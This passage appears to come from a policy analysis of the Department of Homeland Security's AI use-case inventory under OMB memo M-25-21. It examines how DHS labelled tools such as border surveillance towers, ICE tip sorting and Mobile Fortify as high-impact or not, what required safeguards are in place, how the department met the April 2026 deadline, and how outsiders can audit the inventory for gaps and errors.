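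Emily Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that the alert does much more than that. Agents can't watch the entire border, so the system determines where armed officers go and what they ignore. Froude concludes that the alert is a principal basis for sending agents out, and that even an encounter without an arrest can significantly affect a migrant's rights and safety.

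The best reply is that an alert contains very little information. It doesn't identify a person or show that anyone has broken the law. An agent can look at the picture, see that the system has mistaken a cow for a person, and decide not to go. Agents who go out have to judge for themselves what they find. An old-fashioned motion sensor would send them to the same spot, and few people would call the sensor the basis for an arrest.

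This reply is more convincing for the arrest than for the decision to send agents. M-25-21 covers "decisions or actions", and sending officers to intercept somebody is an action. If the alert is the only reason they go to that place, it seems to be the principal basis for sending them. DHS could still argue that sending a patrol has no significant effect until the agents do something, but that is not the reason it gave.

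DHS has also treated a similar task differently. The Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD tool detected people in distress in the water and also left the response to humans. FedScoop reports that it was high-impact before DHS retired it. Its rescue purpose could justify the difference, since a missed swimmer may drown, but a person lost in the desert may also depend on a tower to detect them.

The label will cover more of the border over time. DHS plans to go from 830 surveillance towers to 2,300 by 2034, at a cost of more than $1 billion, according to a report by Congress's audit office cited in *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders* (Gullo, 2026). The figures cover surveillance towers in general, so the AI entry may apply to only some of them.

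The alerts may also start to launch drones. According to *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026), the Border Patrol is looking into drones that would take off within five minutes of an alert from a tower or sensor, and ideally within three. The drones would use AI to find and follow people and send live video to agents. CBP has not decided to buy them. If it did, and alerts launched them automatically, the tool's output would lead to action before any agent had reviewed it, and DHS would need a new reason for its label.

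### Tip processing

DHS labels the tool that summarises and sorts ICE's tips simply "not high-impact" and gives no reason in the entry. M-25-21 requires a reason only when an agency takes a use out of a category presumed to be high-impact, so a reader can't tell whether anyone at DHS considered the question in detail.

The label seems reasonable at first. Sorting tips isn't on OMB's list, and OMB counts "prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails" among the ordinary office uses that agencies may report together. Analysts can still read the full tip, and the model isn't used to make decisions about the person accused.

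The comparison with email fails because of what the tips contain. The suggested category affects which tips get attention first, and a delay of several days could significantly affect the safety of, say, a trafficked child.

Whether the model's output is a principal basis for decisions depends on the workflow. The order of tips hardly matters if analysts read them all the same day, but if they have a backlog of weeks, the suggested category may effectively determine which cases ICE investigates in time. DHS could have explained this in two sentences, and since the entry carries the law enforcement tag, a written reason would have been sensible even if OMB didn't require it.

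### Does an officer's review settle the question?

For most of the uses that it took out of the presumed category, DHS relied on the idea that the AI only supports a human decision. The argument depends on three claims:

1. An officer reviews the output before acting.
2. The officer then decides by independent judgement, using other information as well.
3. The output is therefore not a principal basis for the action.

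Froude's reply also has three parts:

1. The software has already chosen which sources to use, what to leave out and how to present the result.
2. Officers can't see all of these choices, and they can't forget the output once they have seen it.
3. What they do next is therefore based partly on the output, even if they believe they are judging independently.

DHS says that officers review the output, a factual claim for which the public mostly has only the department's word. DHS makes this claim very often. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that at least 58 project descriptions in an earlier edition of the inventory mentioned automation, but that DHS listed only one project as significantly affecting rights or safety without human intervention.

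Even a complete review of the outputs can miss a lot, because officers review only what the software shows them. In a hypothetical example, ICE receives 1,000 tips, of which 40 are urgent, and the model marks 100 as urgent, including 30 of the 40. Analysts could review all 100 and correctly reject the 70 false alarms, but 10 of the 40 urgent tips would still be waiting in the slow queue. Any tool that filters has this problem, and Froude's point about selection is strongest here.

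The second claim, about independent judgement, depends on what the officer can check. An agent can compare a tower's alert with the camera picture in seconds. Checking an extracted address against the rap sheet takes a little longer. An officer who speaks no Spanish can't check a translation from Spanish. Human review is therefore a better safeguard for some of these tools than for others, and a sentence about "human oversight" in the inventory doesn't show how well an officer can check the tool's output.

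Froude goes too far in the other direction. An output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it, and OMB's footnote allows for AI that plays a smaller part. If influence were enough, almost every search engine in a police station would be high-impact. Froude's claim that DHS has declined to classify its AI tools for immigration enforcement as high-impact is also too broad, since Mobile Fortify and the Hurricane Score both received that label.

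One way to make "a principal basis" more precise is to ask how often officers would have acted without the output. For a given set of cases, the difference is

$$\Delta = P(\text{action with the output}) - P(\text{action without it}).$$

Suppose agents respond to 40 of every 100 tower alerts, and would have gone to 2 of those 100 places anyway without the towers. They rejected most of the alerts, so their review is real, but 38 of the 40 trips happened because of the AI. Now suppose officers visit 30 of every 100 addresses that ELITE extracts, and would have found and visited 28 of them by reading the records themselves. In that case, the AI saved time but barely changed where they went. These made-up figures show that DHS can be right that officers review everything, while Froude is right that the output determines where they go.

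OMB doesn't prescribe this test, but an agency could run it by giving the tool's output to some officers and not to others, then comparing what they do. It could also plant known errors and count how many the officers catch. If 50 of 1,000 addresses were wrong, officers who caught four in five errors would go to 10 wrong addresses, while officers who caught one in five would go to 40. Whether ELITE's label is justified depends heavily on that catch rate.

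Without such measurements, the public evidence on how DHS officers treat these outputs comes mainly from testimony and press reports, and it is mixed. The officer in Oregon doubted Mobile Fortify's result, but other agents reportedly trusted a match over documents proving citizenship. JB's account suggests that officers take ELITE's scores seriously enough to skip a house with a low score.

Just Security calls the tendency to defer to automated outputs well documented but gives no figures. For the point about memory, Froude links to a meta-analysis of how fake news creates false memories, which is a different situation from an officer checking an address. Applying an error rate from another setting would be risky, because an agent with a target of eight arrests a day may check less carefully than a volunteer in a laboratory, and an experienced investigator may check more carefully.

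Young's memo defined automation bias as the tendency to favour a machine's suggestions too much and to ignore information that contradicts them, and it told agencies to train operators to resist it. M-25-21 still requires training for high-impact tools but no longer mentions automation bias, though it warns that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision. The training requirement doesn't apply to ELITE or the towers, because they don't have the high-impact label. If an agency cites human review as the reason a tool isn't high-impact, M-25-21 doesn't require it to train the reviewers.

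Just Security objects more broadly that the test covers only the AI's output, not the operation around it. DHS officers often combine many sources of data. The more sources they combine, the easier it is to say that none of them is a principal basis, even if several come from AI and the outcome is somebody's detention. For the 2024 inventory, DHS initially presumed that every AI use related to immigration affected rights, then withdrew many of those labels after applying the principal-basis test.

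The wider view would also cover tools like the USCIS photo check, which has no effect on whether an applicant gets a work permit, so staff would spend time on impact assessments that protect nobody. A narrower fix would be to count an output as a principal basis whenever officers would probably not have acted without it. That would cover the towers and perhaps ELITE, but not the photo check.

### The labels that DHS changed in June

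DHS moved some tools between categories in the June update. FedScoop describes three of the changes:

| Use case | Agency | January label | June label | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | CBP | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database | USCIS | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not | An advanced search function, not a principal basis for any decision |
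| Answer Engine | TSA | A lower category | High-impact | None |

CBP also deleted its earlier answers about safeguards for Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called this perhaps the most troubling of the changed entries. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it," Bowman told FedScoop.

There may be a good reason for the downgrade. The tool's name suggests that travellers use it to confirm their own identity, and CBP might argue that a failed check only sends them to an officer. But M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each such decision, as far as the law allows. OMB's form for the 2025 inventories has a field for the label but none for the reason. DHS's inventory does have one, but DHS left it empty. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s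 AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue more generally that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

DHS did at least give a reason that outsiders can examine for the Consular Consolidated Database. It is right that a search result is not a visa refusal. But if a face match in the database first makes a USCIS officer suspect fraud, the match may well be a principal basis for opening an inquiry. Detecting attempted fraud in government services is also on OMB's list. The phrase "advanced search function" describes how the software works, and it could also describe Mobile Fortify.

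TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool, was the only use that DHS moved up to high-impact. The tool went live on 11 June, the day before the date on the update. DHS didn't explain the new label, but it did answer the risk-management questions. Bowman called the change "one place where the inventory got more honest", and it shows that DHS does sometimes raise a label on review.

ICE's translation tool had already moved in the same direction since the 2024 inventory, possibly in part because OMB changed its list. Young's memo presumed that live translation affected rights if no competent interpreter was present. M-25-21 drops that condition and covers any translation for an interaction that directly informs an official decision. Immigration interviews reasonably fit that description.

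## Checking whether the required safeguards are in place

Once DHS labels a tool high-impact, M-25-21 requires seven safeguards, which OMB calls minimum risk management practices. DHS reports on them in the last nine fields of the tool's inventory entry, mostly by choosing from a fixed set of answers. To judge those answers, a reader needs to know what work each safeguard requires.

| Practice | What OMB requires | What would count as evidence |
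|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and a plan for reducing risks | Error rates on photos, records or interviews like those that officers deal with |
| Impact assessment | A document on the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, with an independent review and the signature of the official who accepts the risk | The document, with its date and the reviewer's comments |
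| Ongoing monitoring | Testing and periodic human review to find harm or declining performance | Results over time, and what the agency changed because of them |
| Operator training | Periodic training specific to the tool | Course content, completion rates and tests of whether officers catch errors |
| Human oversight | Oversight suited to high-impact uses and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm | A rule on what officers must check before acting, and records of whether they follow it |
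| Appeal | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | A procedure that affected people know about, with numbers of cases and outcomes |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | The comments, and what the agency did about them |

An agency must test AI software even if someone else owns it. If the agency has no access to the code, model or data, OMB tells it to run test cases through the service and observe the results, or to give the vendor data to test it with. ICE could test Mobile Fortify by photographing volunteers outdoors, some with pictures in the database and some without, and counting how often the app returns a wrong name.

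A few dozen volunteers would not be enough. Suppose the app gives no wrong names in $n$ trials. The highest error rate $p$ that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

ICE would need about 3,000 trials without an error to be fairly confident that the app gives a wrong name less than once in 1,000 scans.

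Test results from one setting are weaker evidence of how a system will perform in another. OMB lists "being inappropriately repurposed" among the sources of AI risk, and Mobile Fortify sends street photographs to a service that CBP built for travellers. Such reuse could become more common, because the revised DHS directive tells the department to share its models and code between agencies. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that one agency will pick up a model that another has tested and reviewed for a different mission, and that the privacy and civil rights analysis might be entirely different for the new use.

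OMB allows the independent review to be done by anyone within the agency who was not involved in developing the tool, though the DHS AI Explorer's glossary gives an inspector general or an external auditor as examples of a reviewer. OMB also doesn't require agencies to publish their impact assessments, so outsiders usually can't check what the reviewer found.

An appeal is of little use to people who don't know that AI played a part in what happened to them. In the 2024 memo, Young told agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, as far as the law allowed, and to give them a way to contact the agency. M-25-21 keeps the appeal but drops the duty to notify. Someone detained after a false match may therefore have no reason to ask about the app.

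### The missing test for differences between groups

Young's memo also required agencies to test rights-impacting AI in a real-world context for "significant disparities" in performance across demographic groups. Agencies had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and stop using the AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. M-25-21's minimum practices do not include this test.

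The impact assessment must still describe any information in the data about legally protected groups and include plans to deal with negative effects such as unlawful discrimination. Agencies must also monitor for effects that may violate civil rights law. A careful agency would probably compare error rates between groups, but an agency could fill in every field without doing so.

The overall error rate can hide a large difference. Suppose ICE checks 10,000 scans and finds eight wrong names, or one in 1,250. Three of the errors are among 9,000 people from one group and five among 1,000 people from another. The rates are then one in 3,000 and one in 200, so the second group suffers 15 times as many errors per scan. (These numbers are invented.)

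In the Mobile Fortify entry, DHS answers "None" to the question about demographic variables used as model inputs. A model that takes only face images as input can still misidentify people in one group more often than in another, so this answer doesn't show that the model is equally accurate for everyone.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

OMB issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies 365 days to document that their high-impact tools met the minimum practices. If a tool falls short, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". For Mobile Fortify, that would mean turning off the face searches, fingerprint searches and document-reading software. Officers could still look people up by name in other systems.

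Young's memo let agencies ask OMB for up to an extra year for a particular tool, but M-25-21 allows no extensions. An agency that hasn't put the safeguards in place by the deadline must stop using the tool, waive the missing safeguards or run it as a limited pilot, unless it decides the tool is not high-impact after all.

It is doubtful whether the one-year grace period should apply to new tools, because OMB also says that agencies must complete an impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case". This requirement can't apply literally to the Hurricane Score, which ICE had been using since 2019. But ICE launched Mobile Fortify 47 days after OMB issued the memo, and the translation tool, licence plate analysis and résumé screener came later. In January, ICE staff were already using Mobile Fortify, licence plate analysis and the résumé screener, but ICE had not finished the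 assessments for any of the three.

DHS seems to have treated 3 April 2026 as the deadline for every safeguard. This reading has some support, because OMB put the duty to discontinue non-compliant tools in the same paragraph as the 365-day deadline and gave no separate rule for new tools. But OMB's wording better fits the stricter reading, that new tools need a completed assessment before they are deployed. An assessment required before deployment can't serve its purpose if officers have already been using the tool for eight months.

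**Waivers.** The Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the practices for a particular tool, but only on one of two grounds: that following the practice would, on balance, put people's safety or rights at greater risk, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must base the waiver on a written risk assessment of the tool, may not delegate the decision, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. OMB must be told of the waiver within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of its waivers and the reasons for them, as far as the law and government-wide policy allow, or state that it has no active waivers.

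The second ground is broad enough that ICE could argue it needs Mobile Fortify during a large operation, even if the app has no working appeal process. But the officer would have to put that argument in writing and publish at least a summary, so the public would learn more from a waiver than from an "in-progress" entry.

**Pilots.** A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go ahead. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable, and people who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible. The exemption makes sense for a real trial, because an agency often has to use a tool on a small scale to learn how well it works. But OMB doesn't set a maximum number of users or months, so calling a project a pilot doesn't show that it is small or short.

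### What changed between January and June

The table compares ICE's answers for five tools in the January inventory and the June update.

| Tool | January inventory | June update |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | Deployed since 20 May 2025; testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe, appeal and user feedback all "in-progress" | Deployed; monitoring protocols "sufficient", but no results |
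| Licence plate analysis | Deployed; safeguards all "in-progress" | Pilot; safeguard fields empty |
| Interview translation | Pre-deployment; no start date | Deployed since June 2025; vendor, risks and mitigation described |
| Résumé screener | In use since January 2026; testing, impact assessment, independent review and monitoring unfinished | Retired |
| Hurricane Score | Deployed since February 2019; testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and training marked as done; fail-safe "not applicable"; no appeal | Retired |

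Under potential impacts in the January entry for Mobile Fortify, ICE wrote that it would identify them during the impact assessment. The app had by then been in use for eight months, with reportedly more than 100,000 scans, and ICE had not yet listed its possible harms in the inventory. The answer on operator training duplicates the one on monitoring, which looks like a clerical error. MeriTalk reports that DHS was still working to establish "sufficient and periodic training for operators" of both this app and the licence plate tool.

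The update dated 12 June has a new answer on monitoring for privacy and civil rights harms: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that DHS gives no results from this monitoring and no performance rate. ICE still states in the same entry that it doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the models.

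Both statements could be true. CBP might monitor the matching, while ICE monitors how officers use it, for example by reviewing complaints and mistaken arrests. CBP's systems can record that a search returned a high-scoring candidate, but ICE finds out at its office that officers have brought in the wrong person. Unless ICE passes that information to CBP, neither agency can calculate how often a match is wrong.

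The sample would still overrepresent people whom officers bring in, because ICE can check those matches against fingerprints but may learn nothing more about people whom officers scan and release. Good monitoring would need to include some scans of people who were released.

ICE moved its licence plate analysis tool from deployed back to pilot without giving a reason. It also deleted everything it had entered about the tool's safeguards, as Bowman told FedScoop, while acknowledging that the old answers, all "in-progress", had contained little information.

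The fields may be empty because of the new label, since OMB's form requires those answers only for deployed tools. The label is harder to assess. ICE may have cut the tool back to a few users when it couldn't finish the safeguards in time, which would be a sensible response to the deadline, or officers may be using it as before. DHS says the tool became operational in September 2025, so by July 2026 the tool now called a "pilot" had been in use for about ten months. To show that the exemption applies, ICE would need to disclose roughly how many people use the tool, when the trial ends and whether the Chief AI Officer has certified it. The limits on scale and duration matter more here because drivers can hardly opt out of having their plates read.

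**Interview translation.** The January inventory made it look as if ICE was still preparing a translation tool that it had already used for about seven months. Bowman called the new entry "what a good disclosure looks like" because it covers the vendor, the risks and what ICE does about them. But he said that ICE, "intentionally or not", had hidden the tool's use in immigration interviews from the public for a full year.

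Listing a tool at the wrong stage is more serious than most errors in the inventory, because the stage determines which safeguards an agency has to report. The Coast Guard's rescue tool, FLIR 280 HD, may be another example of this error. DHS listed it as a pilot in January, but FedScoop reports that it had been operational since September 2024. That date could also be when the pilot began, which would mean the pilot lasted more than a year.

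DHS gave no reason for retiring the résumé screener or the Hurricane Score. The April deadline is a plausible explanation for the screener, which ICE put into use before it had finished testing it. If ICE couldn't complete the work by then, OMB's rule requires it to retire the tool. Wade Billings of the Theia Institute, a think tank, raised the risk of age and race bias in AI generally. Billings had no test results for the screener, but comparing its scores across groups of applicants would have been a good way to check for bias.

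The deadline explains less about the Hurricane Score, which had the most complete safeguard record of the five. DHS reported in January that ICE had tested it, assessed its impact, set up monitoring and trained its operators, and that the Chief AI Officer had reviewed it. The record was weaker on fail-safes and appeals. ICE called a fail-safe "not applicable" and chose an answer saying that "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" ruled out appeals. That answer combines three very different reasons. A law against appeals would be a conclusive reason not to offer them, but an operational limitation might just mean that ICE doesn't have the staff.

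Under Young's memo, an agency that could not offer an appeal had to create another form of human oversight. M-25-21 calls for an appeal only "when appropriate" and doesn't require a substitute. A person with a high Hurricane Score had no procedure for reporting, for example, that a missed check-in was a recording error.

TSA marked the appeal process as not applicable for Answer Engine, a screening tool that went live more than two months after the deadline. Bowman objected that the tool could lead to somebody being denied travel or detained, and suspected that different people at DHS were checking entries by different standards, "yet both signing off on it".

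### A completed field is not a completed safeguard

The sentence about "sufficient" monitoring in the Mobile Fortify update is a standard answer on the form, not the conclusion of a review. The January entry for the Hurricane Score has the same sentence, although Mobile Fortify searches for faces and the Hurricane Score calculated a risk score from case records. An official chose "yes" and did not have to explain what would make the monitoring sufficient.

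The sentence also covers only protocols, which are plans for monitoring, so ICE could have established them on 11 June without yet collecting any data. Similarly, a "yes" under pre-deployment testing doesn't show when the test took place. A tool that has run since 2019 could have been tested before its launch or last year.

To treat a field as evidence of a safeguard, a reader should be able to find out who did the work, when they did it, what they measured and what they found. Here are two invented answers about monitoring for a face-scanning app:

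- "Yes, the agency has established sufficient monitoring."
- "Between April and June, reviewers compared 4,000 matches with fingerprints. The app had named the wrong person in 14 cases, nine of them from photos taken through car windows. Officers may no longer scan people in vehicles."

The second answer could still be wrong, but an auditor could check it, and it shows that the agency acted on what it learned. It also includes bad news that the public would want to know, an error rate of about one in 286. A department that only counts completed fields would still give both answers the same mark.

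The same caution applies to totals. DHS (2024) reported in December of that year that 24 of its 29 deployed rights- or safety-impacting uses met the minimum practices. The count helps show how much work remains, but it relies on the department's own judgement of what meets the standard. It can also improve without any new safeguards, because a tool leaves the list of those that must comply when an agency retires it, relabels it or turns it back into a pilot.

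In January, ICE answered "in-progress" on required safeguards for Mobile Fortify, an unusually plain admission that its officers were using the app without them. The entry for ELITE has no safeguard answers because DHS determined that the tool is not high-impact, so ICE didn't have to give any. The missing answers don't show that ELITE is safer than Mobile Fortify.

### What happened between April and July

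Bowman, an outside analyst, credited DHS for revisiting the inventory "rather than just letting it gather dust for a year", though he found the revisions "puzzling and uneven". His colleague Quinn Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from the attempt, because much can change in a year and the public should hear about it sooner.

Anex-Ries also asked what had happened between April and July with the tools that previously had no information about safeguards. DHS published the January inventory 65 days before the April deadline. At that point it had 51 active high-impact uses, 32 of them at CBP and ICE, although those in pilot or pre-deployment did not need all the safeguards in place by April. DHS dated its update 70 days after the deadline and posted it about a month later.

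DHS may have finished the safeguards on time but published the spreadsheet late. OMB told agencies to document their compliance within the year and be ready to report it, so the delay doesn't prove that the safeguards were late. Alternatively, DHS may have missed the deadline and either kept using the tools, in breach of M-25-21, or suspended some of them until they complied.

ICE seems unlikely to have suspended Mobile Fortify for long, because the reported number of scans doubled in the months after mid-January. However, the counts are rough, and much of the increase could have come before April. The dates when ICE completed the safeguards would show whether it complied on time. If it signed the app's impact assessment on 2 April, it met that part of the deadline, but if it signed on 10 June, officers should not have been using the app in May.

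DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment on the update. A waiver is one lawful reason a safeguard could be missing, but FedScoop's account mentions none for the five ICE tools. OMB requires agencies without active waivers to say so publicly, so a reader can look for that statement as well as for waivers.

Since the revised DHS directive took effect in September, it matters more which rule a waiver sets aside. Wilkinson reports that waivers under the directive must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the Chief AI Officer should still have to follow OMB's procedure before excusing Mobile Fortify from, say, the appeal requirement. The officer has more discretion to waive rules that exist only in the directive, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman objects that such a waiver never has to expire,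 that DHS doesn't have to tell Congress or the public about it, and that the department's privacy and civil rights staff don't review it independently.

Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that the reference to government-wide policy will restrain anyone much, because a capable Chief AI Officer could write a justification that explains away the conflict. The phrase "unacceptable impediment" is flexible enough to make that a real risk. But if DHS follows OMB's rules, it would at least have to show OMB the justification within 30 days.

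ICE did answer Wilkinson's questions in October about a different matter, a $125 million monitoring contract with Thomson Reuters Special Services. A spokesperson said ICE's use of AI is "subject to applicable governance, use-case documentation, and reporting requirements", and that its information office would assess how the contractor uses AI. The spokesperson didn't say when Mobile Fortify met those requirements.

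## Checking the inventory for gaps and errors

Most of what the public knows about these safeguards comes from the inventory, so its faults matter. A tool may be missing, an entry may have blanks, or a complete entry may be wrong or too vague to be useful. Each fault needs its own check, since counting blank fields, for example, won't reveal a missing tool or an inaccurate entry.

### Is every use on the list?

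The DHS inspector general, the department's internal auditor, can compare the public inventory with DHS's internal one. EconoTimes reports that an inspector general's audit found 66 AI uses on the internal inventory that DHS had left out of its public reporting without formal justification. If those uses were missing from the 2023 public inventory, which had 67 entries, the public saw only about half of the internal list.

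Some or all of the 66 may have qualified for lawful exclusions, such as those for research and sensitive uses. But if nobody wrote down the reason, even an auditor with full access will struggle to tell a lawful exclusion from a mistake or an attempt to hide something.

Agencies can lawfully leave a large share of their AI uses out of their published inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service in June 2025. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 of them, just over half, were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

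The figure of 66 probably comes from an audit that the inspector general published in early 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that the audit also found DHS had documented 13 uses at least a year after it should have reported them. The auditors wrote that the department and its agencies lacked "a formalized process to identify, review, and validate data", as quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. They listed 20 areas for improvement, and DHS agreed with all of their analysis, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). They recommended, among other things, that DHS agencies use the department's common process for tracking AI. The audit predates the January inventory, so DHS may have fixed some of these problems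 since.

Outsiders can't see the internal list, so they have to start from tools they learn about elsewhere, such as from contracts, lawsuits or leaks. DHS also publishes forecasts of contracts it plans to award. FedScoop's *DHS-built surveillance apparatus to surge in year ahead, documents show* used these forecasts to describe coming purchases of surveillance technology. A reader can look for a product from the forecasts in the next edition of the inventory. If it isn't there, DHS may have omitted it or cancelled the purchase, or the product may contain no AI.

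Before calling a tool an omission, it is worth taking these steps:

1. Search for the vendor and for what the tool does, as well as for its name.
2. Search the whole department, because the entry may belong to another agency, as with the social media tool that turned out to be CBP's.
3. Check the separate list of ordinary office uses.
4. Compare the date when staff started using the tool with the date of the edition.
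5. Consider whether one of the exclusions could apply.

ICE's planned assistant, Stella, shows why the first step matters. The inventory lists it as "ICE Enterprise AI Assistant", which Wilkinson learned from ICE's answer to a public records request. Anyone who had read about Stella in the press and searched for it by name would have missed the entry. In July, the entry still listed the tool as in pre-deployment.

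The inventory also gives Stella a name that suggests a chatbot for staff, though ICE describes it as a platform where developers can build, test and deploy new uses of AI. ICE says it may add entries as teams start using the platform. It gave no accuracy figures and didn't name the companies or data involved, saying it was still writing this information and choosing the models.

Mobile Fortify was a temporary gap in the inventory. 404 Media reported on the app about seven months before DHS listed it. DHS may not have broken any rule, because OMB requires only one edition a year and encourages agencies to update more often. That schedule is slow for an app that officers can use 100,000 times before it is listed. If agencies launch tools evenly through the year, the average tool will be in use for six months before the next annual edition, and some will be in use for nearly twelve. Mobile Fortify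 was in use for 253 days before DHS listed it. DHS could have added the app to its July 2025 revision, when officers had been using it for about two months.

The FBI appears to have a much larger gap. Its top AI official said that the bureau has 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory* page, but its public inventory has 50 entries. The FBI is outside DHS, so this is not evidence about the department. There may be innocent reasons for the gap, though they would have to account for 89 uses. Staff may not have started using everything the bureau has approved, some of its work falls under the intelligence exclusion, and it may have approved some tools after the inventory came out.

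Some omissions come from disorganisation. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although the requirement had been developing since 2020. Its officials told auditors that, because of missing documentation and staff turnover, they could not work out why the agency had not published earlier ones (GAO, 2026).

With enough independently discovered tools, outsiders could estimate how many are missing. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Here the inventory is the first catch. If it lists $n$ tools, and outsiders independently learn of $k$ tools, of which $m$ are on the list, the estimated total is

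$$N \approx \frac{nk}{m}.$$

As an invented example, suppose ICE lists 40 active tools, and reporters and lawyers learn of 20, of which 16 are on the list. The method then estimates that ICE has 50 tools, so ten are missing from the list, including six that nobody outside the agency has heard of. This assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find listed and unlisted tools. In practice, journalists look for tools an agency keeps quiet about, which raises the estimate. They also find tools by reading the inventory, which lowers it.

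### Are the fields filled in?

Anyone with the spreadsheet and OMB's instructions can check for blanks. GAO did this for the fiscal year 2022 inventories. It asked 23 civilian agencies about their AI, and 20 of them reported roughly 1,200 current or planned uses. GAO then compared each inventory with the information that federal guidance required and interviewed officials.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), five of 20 agencies gave comprehensive information for every use, and the other 15 had some incomplete or inaccurate data. For example, some left out a use's stage of development or whether they could release the entry to the public. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. These figures count agencies rather than entries, so an agency could be among the 15 because of a few blanks.

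DHS was one of the 15. In Recommendation 18 of the audit, GAO told it to add the required information and make sure the data followed the instructions. DHS agreed, and in March 2024 it sent GAO its 2023 inventory as proof. GAO found that gaps remained and kept the recommendation open.

According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information. Readers can check this second-hand report on GAO's web page for the 2023 audit, which shows the status of Recommendation 18. GAO's 2024 notes on that page listed the recommendation as still open.

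An estimate by Tech Policy Press seems to contradict the February finding. Hendrix wrote that the risk management fields in the January inventory appeared to be "more than 80% empty across all records". But most of these fields are mandatory only for deployed, high-impact uses, and only 55 of the 238 entries were high-impact. If DHS had filled in every field for those 55 and none for the others, the share of blanks would have been

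$$\frac{238-55}{238} \approx 77\%.$$

So most of the 80% is what a reader should expect even from a department that follows the instructions perfectly. The same numbers give a rough idea of how complete the high-impact entries were. If a share $e$ of all the fields is empty, and every filled field belongs to a high-impact entry, the share filled in for those entries is

$$(1-e) \times \frac{238}{55}.$$

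This comes to 87% if 80% are empty, but only 43% if 90% are. "More than 80%" is therefore consistent with either a fairly complete record or a poor one. The calculation is also slightly off in both directions, because some of the 55 were pilots or retired tools and could have blanks, while Hendrix's estimate includes the justification field, which DHS also fills in for tools it ruled not high-impact.

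A better measure would be the share of blanks among deployed, high-impact entries alone. Readers can calculate it from the DHS spreadsheets that Tech Policy Press provides with its tracker, a search tool for the inventory. It would be best to count "in-progress" answers separately, because they fill the field without showing that the safeguard exists.

The previous edition, the 2024 inventory, also had blanks. Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis*, reports that Just Futures Law found missing details about how DHS used some tools, which companies made them and how DHS would monitor them. Shah also reports that some contract numbers didn't match any procurement order, an error that a check for blanks would miss.

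### Are the answers true and informative?

In its next audit, GAO examined how DHS used AI for cybersecurity. The inventory listed two such uses, but DHS officials said that one of them wasn't AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). DHS had a process for reviewing entries before adding them, but it acknowledged that the process did not include checking whether a tool was AI.

Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole list. The weakness in the review process mattered more, because it could have affected any entry. In October 2024, DHS issued guidance that made an inventory manager in each agency responsible for accuracy and told the managers to consult people who know the technology. An official at headquarters then reviews the agencies' submissions. GAO closed its recommendation because of this guidance. The new process evidently doesn't catch every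 error, because the January 2026 inventory listed ICE's interview translation tool as pre-deployment when staff were already using it.

GAO also examined the tool that was AI, which the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses to avoid sharing personal information unnecessarily. GAO compared CISA's management of the tool with 11 practices from its own framework for accountable AI. CISA fully followed four and partly followed five. It had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether that data was reliable. By January 2025 it had done both, and it had also begun to track the rate of false detections on a dashboard that analysts check every month. The inventory doesn't include a comparable figure for Mobile Fortify. Auditors have to examine a tool itself to get that kind of information.

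Outsiders rarely have that kind of access, but they can compare an entry with other documents. The common types have different strengths:

| Source | What a reader can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | What an agency bought, when and for how much | Staff may not use the product, or may use only part of it |
| Privacy document | What information the agency planned to collect and keep | Practice may have changed since the agency wrote it |
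| Court filing or testimony | How particular officers used the tool | The case may be unusual |
| Leaked manual | What the tool can do and what officers see | It may be out of date, and it doesn't show how often officers use each function |
| Earlier version of the inventory | What DHS has changed | DHS often gives no reason |

The 15-year retention rule for Mobile Fortify comes from an internal privacy form, the app's two wrong names for one woman come from court testimony, and the official confirmation that NEC supplies the matching software comes from the inventory. No single document has all three. The privacy form dates from February 2025, three months before ICE officers started using the app, so it is better evidence of the plan than of what officers do now.

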